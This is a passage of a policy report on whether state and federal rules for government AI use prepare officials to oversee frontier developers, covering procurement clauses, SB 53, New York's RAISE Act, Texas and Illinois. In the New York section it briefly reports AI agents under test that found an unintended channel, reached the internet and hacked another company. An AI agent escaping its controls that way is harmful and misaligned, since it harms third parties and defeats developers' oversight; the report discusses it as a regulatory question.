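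If the ruling stands, it could matter to every frontier developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. The ruling can be read more narrowly, since Katsas also relied on the contract dispute. But a cautious company might still weaken its safeguards for government customers in case the broader reading applies.

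### Do these contracts prepare officials to oversee developers?

On the hopeful view, purchasing teaches officials to question AI companies. An official who reads system cards, asks how a developer ran its tests and checks whether an update weakened the guardrails is doing a small version of frontier oversight, much more so than one who fills in an inventory. Contracts are also quick to revise. GSA went from first draft to final clause in about seven months, with two rounds of comments. Legislators could later adopt terms that companies had shown they could follow.

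GSA's clause supports this view better than anything else in the federal purchasing rules. But the clause became mandatory only in October, so it is too early to know whether officials use their right to test or just file the vendors' documents.

The Anthropic dispute supports the less hopeful view that contracts serve the buyer. The department used its purchasing power to press Anthropic to drop two safety limits, which is nearly the opposite of what a frontier regulator would do. A buyer may have good reasons to want fewer limits, but countries regulate frontier AI for other reasons. A model could satisfy every term in M-26-04 and still help someone outside government design a pathogen.

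The dispute also showed how little the government had learned about the model from vetting it. Anthropic had passed an 18-month security review and held the highest cloud security approvals for unclassified work. Yet at the appeals court hearing in May, judges still worried that Claude was unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The reviews presumably covered matters such as the company's security and where its software ran. They did not establish how the model would behave in a war, and the government ended up arguing about trust. Better testing could have narrowed that argument, but it could not have settled whether a private company should have a veto over lawful uses.

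Purchasing power also failed to win compliance, at least from this company. Anthropic estimated that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and still refused. Unlike a buyer's terms, a regulator's rules would apply whether or not the company wanted the government's business.

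The most worrying effect may be that developers become less candid. Frontier oversight depends on them admitting what their models cannot safely do. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not ready for autonomous weapons, and within weeks the government was trying to cut his company off from its defense customers. Other developers could reasonably decide to keep such doubts to themselves, even when CAISI asks about them.

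### Dependence on the companies

The government has found it hard to do without Anthropic. It wanted the company to keep providing Claude for up to six months after the designation, while forbidding other defense contractors to use Claude. Judge Lin noted that officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model. On October 27, with the Pentagon's exclusion still in force, GSA expanded a deal that gives federal agencies a 40 percent discount on Claude with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

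A discount like this makes it cheap for agencies to start using a model, but they may later find it expensive to stop. If a frontier regulator then wanted to suspend that model, it would have to consider every agency that relied on it, and those agencies could lobby against the suspension.

The administration's answer is to buy from more companies. NSPM-11 directs the national security agencies to bring in the most advanced models from multiple vendors. By then the Defense Department had announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. Using several vendors should make it easier to drop any one of them. It also lets a department replace one that raises safety objections, as Hegseth pointed out to Anthropic. But it helps less with oversight of the industry as a whole, because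 the government would then have commercial ties to most of the companies it might need to restrain.

### Has a frontier law copied a contract term?

There is no confirmed example so far. The closest comparison is California's SB 53, whose duties overlap with some of the newer contract terms.

| Contract term | Nearest duty in SB 53 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Give the agency a model, system or data card (M-26-04) | Publish a safety framework and review it every year | A card describes a product; the framework covers how the company manages risk |
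| Report a change that weakens guardrails within seven days (GSA clause) | Report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat | GSA can hear of a problem before anything has gone wrong |
| Let the government test the model (GSA clause) | None | California has no independent way to check what developers report |
| Lose the contract for a serious breach (M-26-04 and GSA clause) | Pay civil penalties | A company can avoid the contract by not selling |

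California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, before OMB issued M-26-04 or GSA drafted its clause, so it cannot have copied these terms. M-24-18 and M-25-22 preceded SB 53, and all three address testing and risk management, but that overlap is not evidence that California's legislators used the memos. The draft Great American AI Act came after M-26-04, but Bullock traces some of the draft's transparency provisions to SB 53, not to federal contracts.

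OMB seems to have taken its documentation requirements from the industry. Vought describes acceptable use policies and system cards as documents that developers already produce, so M-26-04 mostly made an existing practice a condition of selling to the government.

The seven-day notice is the GSA term most worth copying. A law on frontier AI could require every large developer, whether or not it sells to the government, to give this notice to a body that had already tested the earlier version of the model.

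## California: state technology and emergency offices given frontier duties

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, assigns duties to two offices that had already worked on the state's internal AI program. The Department of Technology compiles the state's AI inventory and now advises on which developers the law should cover. The Office of Emergency Services had studied how generative AI could threaten infrastructure and now receives reports from developers. The federal government, by contrast, gave OMB and the chief AI officers almost no role in testing frontier models.

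This makes California a promising place to look for evidence that regulating the government's own use of AI helps prepare it to oversee frontier developers. But both offices existed before the state's rules on its own use of AI, so lawmakers could have chosen them for other reasons.

### The state's rules for its own AI

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-12-23 in September 2023, directing agencies to look for good uses of generative AI, write guidelines for buying it, train their staff and run pilot projects. He also ordered an analysis, involving the emergency office, of how generative AI could threaten the state's critical energy infrastructure. This analysis was closer to frontier oversight than the order's other tasks because it dealt with what outsiders might do with AI, not how the state should use it.

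A month later Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 302* (2023), which requires the Department of Technology to inventory high-risk automated decision systems in state agencies. SB 896 (2024) continued the emergency office's infrastructure work and requires agencies to tell people when they are communicating with generative AI.

### From no high-risk systems to six

The first inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), listed no high-risk systems. The department had emailed 204 agencies a definition and a form, and 198 replied.

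The answer was hard to believe because the prison system, one of the agencies that replied, had used software for years to score prisoners' risk of reoffending. The inventory also listed fraud detection as an example of what automated systems do well, although no agency had reported such a system. Piedmont Exedra's *California admits using high-risk AI* reports that sources told CalMatters, a news site that covers state government, that the answer was startling because there were prominent counterexamples.

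The law's definition covers any system that assists or replaces a human decision with legal or similarly significant effects, such as those on a person's housing, job or health care. This is broader than OMB's "principal basis" test and should catch more systems, so the definition was not the problem. However, agencies applied it to themselves, and the first inventory describes reminding them to reply but not checking what they reported.

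The second inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory*, came out in June 2026. It lists six systems in use, one in development and one that its agency had abandoned. The prison system uses three of the six, which assess prisoners' needs, predict reoffending and recommend penalties for parole violations. California State University uses one program to detect cheating in online exams and another to detect AI-written essays. The Employment Development Department uses software that flags possible fraud in unemployment claims.

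Some of these systems have serious consequences. For example, the prison system excludes anyone with the highest score for reoffending risk from its community reentry programs.

The Department of Technology worked harder on the second inventory. It interviewed the agencies that had reported high-risk systems, asking whether they had switched on the relevant features and whether the output affected people. Six agencies then withdrew seven systems. Most of these withdrawals look right. For example, one system was cybersecurity software and another was a camera system with its automated features turned off. But the department describes no such interviews with agencies that had reported nothing, so its checks were much better at removing systems from the list than at finding missing ones.

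Critics who had requested the department's survey data argued in CalMatters (2026) that regulating technology through transparency will fail and will not even tell the public what the government is doing. Stocktonia (2026) reports that the law exempts the courts, although courts in Los Angeles and Riverside counties have begun testing an AI tool that drafts orders and research memos. It also reports that the inventory omits California State University's contract with OpenAI for a version of ChatGPT.

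The law may not cover that contract. It defines an automated decision system as one that issues a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, and a chatbot mostly writes text. California's inventory, like the federal one, has the least information about the products through which state employees use frontier models.

Only two of the eight listed systems clearly used a general-purpose generative model. One university campus tried a customized GPT for screening job applications and dropped it. The Department of Cannabis Control is building a tool with OpenAI's technology to judge whether cannabis packaging appeals to children. Its staff sensibly compared the tool's answers with those of human inspectors on hundreds of images, but this tested only one narrow task. The Department of Technology reviewed the risk assessment.

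### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, are "large frontier developers" and have more duties.

Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card containing this information meets the requirement.

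Large developers must also publish any material change to their safety framework within 30 days and justify it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must send the emergency office a summary of the risks from their internal use of models. They may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

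The law bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they make them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. It also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger. The protection originally covered contractors, but legislators removed them, so an outside tester who finds a serious danger has less protection than an employee.

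The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with over $500 million in revenue. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the clause sets no penalty for failing to do so.

SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a frontier developer and the federal government. A federal purchasing term could therefore override a state safety duty, but only if it were impossible or nearly impossible to comply with both.

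The critics' objection to the inventory applies here too, because SB 53 also relies on organizations to describe their own risks. SB 53 does penalize false statements, which the inventory law does not. But Kwon and Casper point out that California has no registration system to identify the developers the law covers. The Department of Technology had a list of 204 agencies to follow up with, while the emergency office may not notice if a lesser-known developer crosses the computing threshold and doesn't report it.

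### Which office does what

SB 53 divides the work among four offices:

| Office | Duties under SB 53 | Earlier part in the internal AI program |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Emergency Services | Reviews incident reports; receives summaries of risks from internal use; reports yearly totals | Analyzed threats to infrastructure |
| Department of Technology | Recommends updates to the law's definitions every year | Compiles the inventory and advises agencies |
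| Government Operations Agency | Hosts a group that plans CalCompute, a public computing cluster, if the Legislature funds it | Oversees the Department of Technology |
| Attorney General | Sues for penalties; receives whistleblower reports and publishes yearly totals | No role in the inventory |

The 24-hour warning about an imminent danger goes to an appropriate authority, which could be the police, so the emergency office may not be the first to hear about an emergency. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written just before the bill passed, explains that law enforcement can respond quickly in ways the emergency office may not be able to. The emergency office still gets a report by the usual 15-day deadline. Its main job is to work out what happened and decide who else should know, so it needs analysts more than rescue teams.

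Only the attorney general can sue a developer for civil penalties under SB 53, but incident reports go to the emergency office. The law allows that office to share the reports with other state agencies but does not require it to. Enforcement may therefore depend on how well the two offices cooperate.

### How the duties reached these offices

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier proposed SB 1047, which would have created a new Board of Frontier Models within the Government Operations Agency to issue regulations and set auditing standards. The Legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it that September. SB 1047 already contained the plan for CalCompute, so the Government Operations Agency's role in SB 53 came from the earlier frontier bill rather than from the AI inventory.

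The July 2025 version of SB 53 would instead have had the attorney general receive the incident reports and update the definition of a covered developer by regulation, according to an analysis that month by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) reports that the state Justice Department, which the attorney general runs, wanted eight staff and about $2 million a year for this work and could not do it without extra money. Amendments on September 5 instead gave the incident reports to the emergency office and the definitions to the Department of Technology.

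Cost may have been one reason for the move, but it is unclear whether the move saved the state money. The California Legislature's later analysis, *SB 53* (2025), estimated that the emergency office might need a few million dollars a year and the Department of Technology hundreds of thousands.

Opposition to the bill is a better-documented reason, at least for the definitions. In September the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the transfer of this job from the attorney general to the Department of Technology among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". The transfer made the job less powerful, because the attorney general could have changed the definition directly, while the department can only make recommendations to the Legislature. Legislators also dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee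 does not attribute the transfer to the department's experience with the inventory.

The official digest at the top of SB 53 mentions the inventory as existing law in the paragraph about CalCompute. It does not mention the inventory in connection with the department's advice on definitions, so it does not show a link between the two.

### Did the infrastructure analysis lead to the reporting role?

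Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047 offers some support for a link. He cited the infrastructure analyses under his 2023 order as an example of expert work informing policymakers about AI risk. A year later he signed a law that sent developers' reports to the emergency office, which had worked on those analyses. His staff could have suggested the office while legislators were negotiating the September amendments.

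However, the emergency office had been doing this work for well over a year when the July draft gave the incident reports to the attorney general. If its experience had made it the obvious choice, the drafters would probably have chosen it sooner. The September committee analysis mentions the infrastructure work only when it quotes the veto message, and it gives no reason for choosing the emergency office to receive the reports.

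Newsom and the Legislature may have given the office both assignments because of its older security work. It oversees the California Cybersecurity Integration Center and the State Threat Assessment System, according to the Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). That makes it a sensible place to send a study of AI threats to the power grid and a report about stolen model weights.

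The infrastructure work could still help the office do its new job. Someone who has studied how AI could help attack a power grid should find it easier to judge a developer's report about a cyberattack. But that experience comes from studying outside threats, so it would not show that rules on how agencies buy and use AI had the same benefit.

The office did not seem to think it had much AI expertise to spare. For SB 833, a separate bill on human oversight of agencies' AI systems, it wanted six full-time staff and private training to keep them up to date with AI. An analysis by the California Legislature put the cost at about $4.6 million in the first year and $2.6 million a year after that. Agencies have an incentive to ask for a lot when they estimate a bill's cost, but an office with a strong AI team would presumably need less outside training.

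The emergency office's record with a much larger technology project is also discouraging. The office expected to finish a new 911 system by 2022, at a five-year cost of $132 million. By March 2026 it had spent $456.6 million and expected to finish in 2030. A system for receiving reports from a few AI developers should be far easier to build. But legislators will also depend on the office to tell them about those developers' problems, and the Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's staff found that its earlier updates on the 911 system had omitted or understated significant problems.

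### Can inventory work help with the definitions?

The inventory may help the Department of Technology perform its new role, though it is probably not why the department was given that role. By January 1, 2027, the department must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider whether the definitions are simple, whether a company can tell before training a model that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify this.

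The department should know better than most why outside verification matters. Under the same legal definition, agencies reported no high-risk systems in the first inventory and six in use in the second. Officials who remember this should be wary of any threshold that only the developer can check. This experience is modest preparation for overseeing frontier developers, but it will matter little unless it affects the department's recommendations.

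The inventory is less useful for the technical question of where to set the threshold. The September committee analysis warns that as training becomes more efficient, developers may need less computing power to build a model capable of catastrophic harm. The department might then have to recommend a threshold based on what a model can do. To do that well, it would need people who understand capability tests, and very little in its inventory involves such tests.

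The draft Great American AI Act would give CAISI's director a similar yearly task, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. CAISI seems a better fit because it already tests frontier models. California could get some of the same benefit by asking outside testers for advice, and SB 53 already requires the department to consult academics, companies and other groups.

### What the working group contributed

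SB 53's main ideas came from outside the state's internal AI program. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley.

In its June 2025 report, the group recommended that developers disclose how they assess and reduce risks. It warned against secrecy by comparing it to the tobacco industry's hiding of what it knew about smoking. It also suggested an incident reporting system that would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. SB 53 includes a version of this system in which members of the public can also report incidents, but the emergency office does not have to review their reports.

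It argued for whistleblower protection because a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. Rules that cover only illegal conduct might then not protect an employee who reported the breach. SB 53 partly solves the problem by making it a violation for large developers to breach their own frameworks.

Legislators did not follow all of the group's advice. The group favored independent evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement for outside audits, which would have started in 2030. The group also cautioned against thresholds based on company size, because small developers can build powerful models. Business groups used this argument against the $500 million revenue threshold, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The threshold is still defensible, since smaller frontier developers must report incidents and are exempt only from some of the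 more burdensome duties. But a small company with a very dangerous model would not have to publish a safety framework.

The September committee analysis names the working group's report, SB 1047 and the EU AI Act as inspirations for the rules on who is covered. Some of the duties came from the companies' own practices. Anthropic, which supported the bill, wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other frontier developers already followed. None of these sources is a rule about the state's own use of AI. An inventory entry and a developer's transparency report both describe a system's purpose and risks, but the documents developers already published are a much closer model for the transparency report.

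### Money, staff and the first year

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, but the state does not have to publish any results until January 2027, when the emergency office's yearly reports on incidents and the attorney general's reports on whistleblowers begin. Both will contain only anonymized totals. In the meantime, outsiders cannot get individual incident reports through public records requests.

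The 2025 estimates are a poor guide to what the offices are spending because they came before the law passed. In 2026 the Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee scheduled an item on the Department of Technology's SB 53 work for a vote without discussion, so legislators were at least considering the department's needs.

The governor's proposed 2026–27 budget gives the emergency office 1,914 positions and $3 billion, most of it for grants and disaster funding. These totals don't show how many people can assess an AI incident. Knowing who reviews the reports and where they worked before would be more useful. If several of them had tested AI for other state agencies, that would be better evidence that such experience carries over to frontier oversight than anything in SB 53's text.

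The first incident report may not show whether the office understood the incidents it reviewed, either. Few companies train models above the computing threshold, so readers could easily guess from even an anonymized total which developer had a problem. If the office leaves out enough detail to prevent this, legislators may have too little information to judge.

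## New York, Texas and other states

California gave the duties for overseeing frontier AI developers to offices that had at least worked on the state's own AI. New York gave these duties to its financial regulator instead of its technology office. Texas had agencies report their AI systems before California published its first inventory of state AI systems, but Texas has no law on frontier developers.

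### New York's rules for its own agencies

New York's Office of Information Technology Services, which runs computer systems for state agencies, issued an AI policy in January 2024. It tells agencies to assess the risks of their AI systems and keep humans in charge of decisions that affect the public.

In December 2024 New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the LOADinG Act (Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government). The version legislators passed focused on human review and regular impact assessments. Amendments in early 2025 required the state's technology office to keep an inventory of agencies' automated decision-making tools and publish information about them.

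In April 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of AI use at the state's agencies for aging, prisons, motor vehicles and transportation. He found that the state's central guidance was inadequate and that the four agencies had no specific procedures for testing AI for accuracy or bias. The audit covered only these four, and other agencies may have done better. But an agency that doesn't test the AI it uses can offer little expertise in testing frontier models.

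### What the RAISE Act requires

Two months after the audit, the legislature passed the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education), New York's law on frontier developers. Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She had already agreed on changes with legislators, and signed them on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The changes brought the Act close to California's SB 53. The amended Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

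The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue, and most of its duties on safety frameworks and transparency reports. It is stricter about incidents, which a developer must report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

New York also requires large developers to register, which California does not. To develop or operate a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a statement of its names, offices, main owners and contacts, and renew it every two years. The state will publish a list of those that file. The fine for not filing is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. Smaller frontier developers don't have to register, so New York could still overlook one, as California could.

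The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Unlike SB 53, the Act has no section protecting whistleblowers, although the attorney general's office runs a portal for them.

A new office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS) will receive the reports. It can write regulations, including rules that expand what developers must report, so it won't have to ask the legislature every time the technology changes. From 2028 it must publish a yearly report with anonymized incident totals and any changes it recommends to the law.

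The office will need good technical judgment to decide which incidents count. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes a case from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of a group of AI agents, most of them running on an unreleased model. The agents found an unintended way to communicate, got onto the internet and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

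OpenAI may not have had to report this under New York's law. If nobody was hurt and the damage was below $1 billion, the hack would count only if a model had deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Finding a hidden channel might or might not count as deception. The office will need someone who understands the agents well enough to argue the point with OpenAI.

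### Why a financial regulator?

State officials said at the time that putting the office in DFS would build on the department's experience with complex, high-risk industries, according to *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025). DFS supervises banks, insurers and other financial companies.

Its record makes this believable. DFS collected $575 million in penalties over five years, according to *New York financial regulator marks 15 years, cites consumer recoveries* (2026). The technology office has no comparable experience penalizing companies. DFS had also expanded its staff for a new technology before. Kaitlin Asrow, its acting head when Hochul signed the Act, had spent four years leading its research and innovation division, which regulated blockchain companies. Her staff grew by 60 people in that time, according to *Top crypto regulator Adrienne Harris steps down* (Schwartz, 2025).

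DFS's cybersecurity work is the closest match. Since 2017 DFS has required financial companies to run a security program and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the Assembly, compared it to existing laws that require companies to set up and document security programs and notify the authorities of breaches. He wrote that New York had "led on cybersecurity regulation" (Bores, in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*). In 2024 DFS wrote to financial companies about the cyber risks of AI, and in 2026 it issued advice on frontier models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026).

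The shared 72-hour deadline is weaker evidence than it looks. It was already in the bill that legislators passed in June 2025, before DFS was set to receive the reports, and European data protection law has the same deadline.

That earlier bill would have required developers to show their unredacted safety protocols to the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services and to the attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). None of the known versions gave the technology office a leading role.

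MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* attributes the decision to send reports to DFS instead of the attorney general to a wish to align with California. That might explain why the attorney general no longer receives the reports, but not why DFS does, because California sends its reports to an emergency office. The governor, who negotiated the changes, may also have wanted more control, since the governor nominates the head of DFS while voters elect the attorney general. This is a guess, as nobody involved has given it as a reason.

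Money may be another reason. DFS already charges the companies it supervises for the cost of supervising them, and the RAISE Act makes large frontier developers pay for the new office in the same way. This avoids the very small budgets that most of the chief AI officers in Washington got from their agencies. However, a handful of companies will pay for the whole office and will complain if it grows. They can't refuse to pay, so this funding is safer than voluntary funding.

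The law firm Alston & Bird notes that DFS can now regulate large AI developers outside finance, which is a big step for a department used to regulating banks. Its experience should help it read a safety framework skeptically and notice when a company is stalling, but it has much less experience with bioweapons or with models that evade human control. That gap may matter less at first than it would for CAISI, because the Act doesn't require the office to test models.

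### The new office's first hire

Hochul proposed in January 2026 that the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) oversee several of the state's AI laws (Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026)). DIGIT has opened registration for large developers, who must register by January 1, 2027 (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)).

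The office announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, in September 2026. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reports that he had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company in California, and teaches compliance at Fordham's law school. He is a sensible choice for checking whether companies follow their own safety plans, but he did not come from the technology office or from an agency that had applied its AI policy. Later hires could come from either, and their backgrounds would be better evidence than a single appointment.

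The attorney general set up her own AI unit in November to enforce state AI laws and investigate harms (StateScoop, *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement*, 2026). New York therefore has two new teams working on frontier developers, and neither is in the office that runs the inventory.

Narayan also suggests that states could share developers' confidential safety reports over a platform that financial regulators already have, without new legislation. If New York did this, it would be reusing an institution for frontier oversight, as supporters of internal-use rules hope will happen. But the institution would come from regulating financial companies rather than the government's own use of AI.

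The only obvious trace of New York's own AI work in the RAISE Act is an exemption for Empire AI, a research computing consortium that the state supports.

Legislators may soon expand DIGIT's duties. A proposed second RAISE Act would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and could limit the computing power that AI companies use (StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026)). Officials would then have to evaluate auditors as well as developers.

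### Texas: from an inventory to a law on AI

Texas started by examining its own agencies' use of AI. House Bill 2060, enacted in 2023, created an AI advisory council and gave agencies until July 1, 2024 to report every automated decision system they were developing, using or buying. Representative Giovanni Capriglione, the Republican who wrote the bill, became co-chair of the council.

In December 2024 Capriglione filed House Bill 1709, the first version of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act. It would have put substantial duties on private companies that built or used high-risk AI. Capriglione had already written the inventory law and led the council that studied agencies' AI, which links the two kinds of rules. But the bill's text more likely came from a Colorado law with very similar duties, enacted earlier that year, than from his work on agencies' AI.

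Business groups objected, and in March 2025 Capriglione filed a much narrower bill, House Bill 149. Governor Greg Abbott signed it in June, and it took effect in January 2026. The table shows what happened to the main duties.

| Duty | First bill (HB 1709) | Law (HB 149) |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI | Companies that build or use it | Dropped; the law bans only intentional discrimination |
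| Write impact assessments | Companies that use high-risk AI | Dropped |
| Tell people they are dealing with AI | Companies and agencies that use high-risk AI | State agencies and health care providers |
| Avoid "social scoring", or rating people on their behavior | Everyone | Government only |

Companies still have some duties, such as not building AI with the intention of encouraging suicide or crime. If someone complains, the attorney general can demand a description of a system's purpose, training data, outputs and known limitations. This description is a lot like an inventory entry, but also like the model cards that developers already publish. The law has no provisions on safety frameworks or catastrophic risk.

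The legislature was stricter about the state's own use of AI. Senate Bill 1964, also from 2025, requires agencies to keep an inventory of their AI and to assess the systems that need "heightened scrutiny". Its author, Senator Tan Parker, was the advisory council's other chair.

Texas's technology agency, the Department of Information Resources, had collected the inventories and now also runs a "sandbox" where companies can test AI with relief from some state rules. As in California, an existing body took on private-sector work. But that work consists of relaxing rules for companies, and the new state AI council that advises on it can't issue binding rules.

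On the evidence so far, the Texas law looks more like a substitute for frontier regulation than a first step toward it. Legislators started with a bill that put duties on both companies and the state, then removed most of the duties on companies and kept those on the state. I doubt that the inventory caused this, because business groups would have fought the first bill whether or not agencies had listed their AI. The Texas Legislature holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so the next real chance for a frontier law is in 2027. If supporters of such a law cite what agencies learned, that would be some evidence that the Texas law was a first step. If opponents say Texas has already dealt with AI, the inventory will have done some harm.

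### Why inventories come first

*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026), a study of North Carolina, offers a simple explanation for why governments regulate themselves first. It draws on interviews with nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council and an analysis of 49 documents from 19 states. The Sanskrit words in the title are terms used by the economist Amartya Sen. Niti means formal rules and institutions, and nyaya means what they deliver to people.

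North Carolina's governor could create inventories and oversight teams without the legislature. The state's internal AI framework requires agencies to keep inventories, and an executive order in September 2025 directed each cabinet agency to set up an oversight team. Enforcement against parties outside government, or a right for people to sue, would require legislation. One council member recalled that the thinking before the council existed was that "there's probably not going to be legislative action on this".

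The legislature has been slow. Senate Bill 735 would make AI developers report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. It was filed in March 2025, went to a budget committee the next day, and was still there in September 2026. Another bill, on deepfakes and liability for AI errors, was also stuck in committee. Legislators had not voted down either bill.

Gaikwad and colleagues give further reasons why inventories are easier:

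- A statute has to survive lawsuits, including federal challenges to state regulation. An order telling agencies to list their own systems rarely faces any.
- An inventory fits into an existing office's routine. A complaints process needs new staff and legal powers.
- States copy each other's tools, and inventories keep recurring. A Texas report in the study recommended them, along with risk assessments, and so did one from Oklahoma.

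The study is mainly about whether residents can challenge a state's own use of AI, and it barely covers frontier developers. But its argument applies even more strongly to developers, because a governor can give orders to an agency but can't fine a private company without a law that allows it.

This explanation doesn't fit every state. California and Texas wrote their inventories into statute, and New York did the same after starting with an office policy. Their legislatures could have regulated companies at the same time. Politics probably explains more in these states than legal authority does. Agencies seldom lobby hard against completing an inventory, whereas companies lobby against duties that cost them money. Companies can also ask the federal government to override state laws, but the federal proposals that Gaikwad and colleagues reviewed would leave states free to set rules for the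 AI they buy.

If inventories come first because they are easy, their timing is very weak evidence of whether they help. Almost any government that eventually regulates frontier developers will have done something easier beforehand, and it will probably also have had an AI task force and a chatbot policy.

Gaikwad and colleagues also warn of a danger they call "legitimacy before protection". People may see the inventories and published plans, conclude that the government has AI under control, and lose interest in stronger rules. The researchers have not shown that this happens, but they propose watching whether North Carolina officials cite the plan as a reason to wait, and whether legislators pass bills to carry it out in the 2027 session. Their interviews are of limited use here because advisory council members are unlikely to say that their own work made stronger rules less likely.

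### Illinois and the list of frontier laws

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It goes further than the other two states' laws by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The table's Illinois dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and its information on who receives the state's incident reports comes from a news summary, Particle.news' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third‑Party Audits of Frontier AI*.

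| State | Frontier law signed | Duties begin | Who receives incident reports | Inventory of the state's own AI beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | September 2025 | January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | Yes, under a 2023 law |
| New York | December 2025, amended March 2026 | January 2027 | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | Required by law from early 2025 |
| Illinois | July 2026 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | Unclear |

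Illinois had studied AI before 2026 through a task force with four working groups. Gaikwad and colleagues include the task force's report in their study. It is unclear whether state agencies had also compiled a full inventory. Dougherty (2026) reports in Capitol News Illinois that legislators based the state's bill on the bills from California and New York.

Virginia took a smaller step in 2026, enacting a law that orders a study of independent organizations that would verify AI developers' safety. As in Texas, legislators weakened the bill before passing it. Earlier versions would have created a licensing system for these organizations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

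All three frontier laws could lose much of their force if Congress passes a preemption clause like the one in the draft Great American AI Act, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes.

### How much can three states prove?

California, New York and Illinois are only three cases, and they are not independent. New York rewrote its law to match California's, and Illinois borrowed from both, so the three laws are closer to one case than to three. An inventory that helped California's legislators could have influenced all three laws, but so could anything else that shaped California's law.

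The states without frontier laws are more informative. Texas and North Carolina told agencies to list their AI. Maryland's public inventory has 75 uses and Connecticut's has 31 systems, according to Gaikwad and colleagues. None of these four states is on the list of those with frontier laws, so an inventory is not enough to produce such a law, at least within a few years. It is harder to say whether a state needs an inventory first. If Illinois turns out not to have had one, that would show it isn't necessary.

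However, research cited in *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws on AI. The paper counts 31 states with such committees, 18 of which had published reports. But setting up a committee is different from making an inventory of the government's own AI systems, and a state whose politicians care about AI is likely to set up a committee and pass laws even if neither leads to the other. Only three states have gone on to regulate frontier developers.

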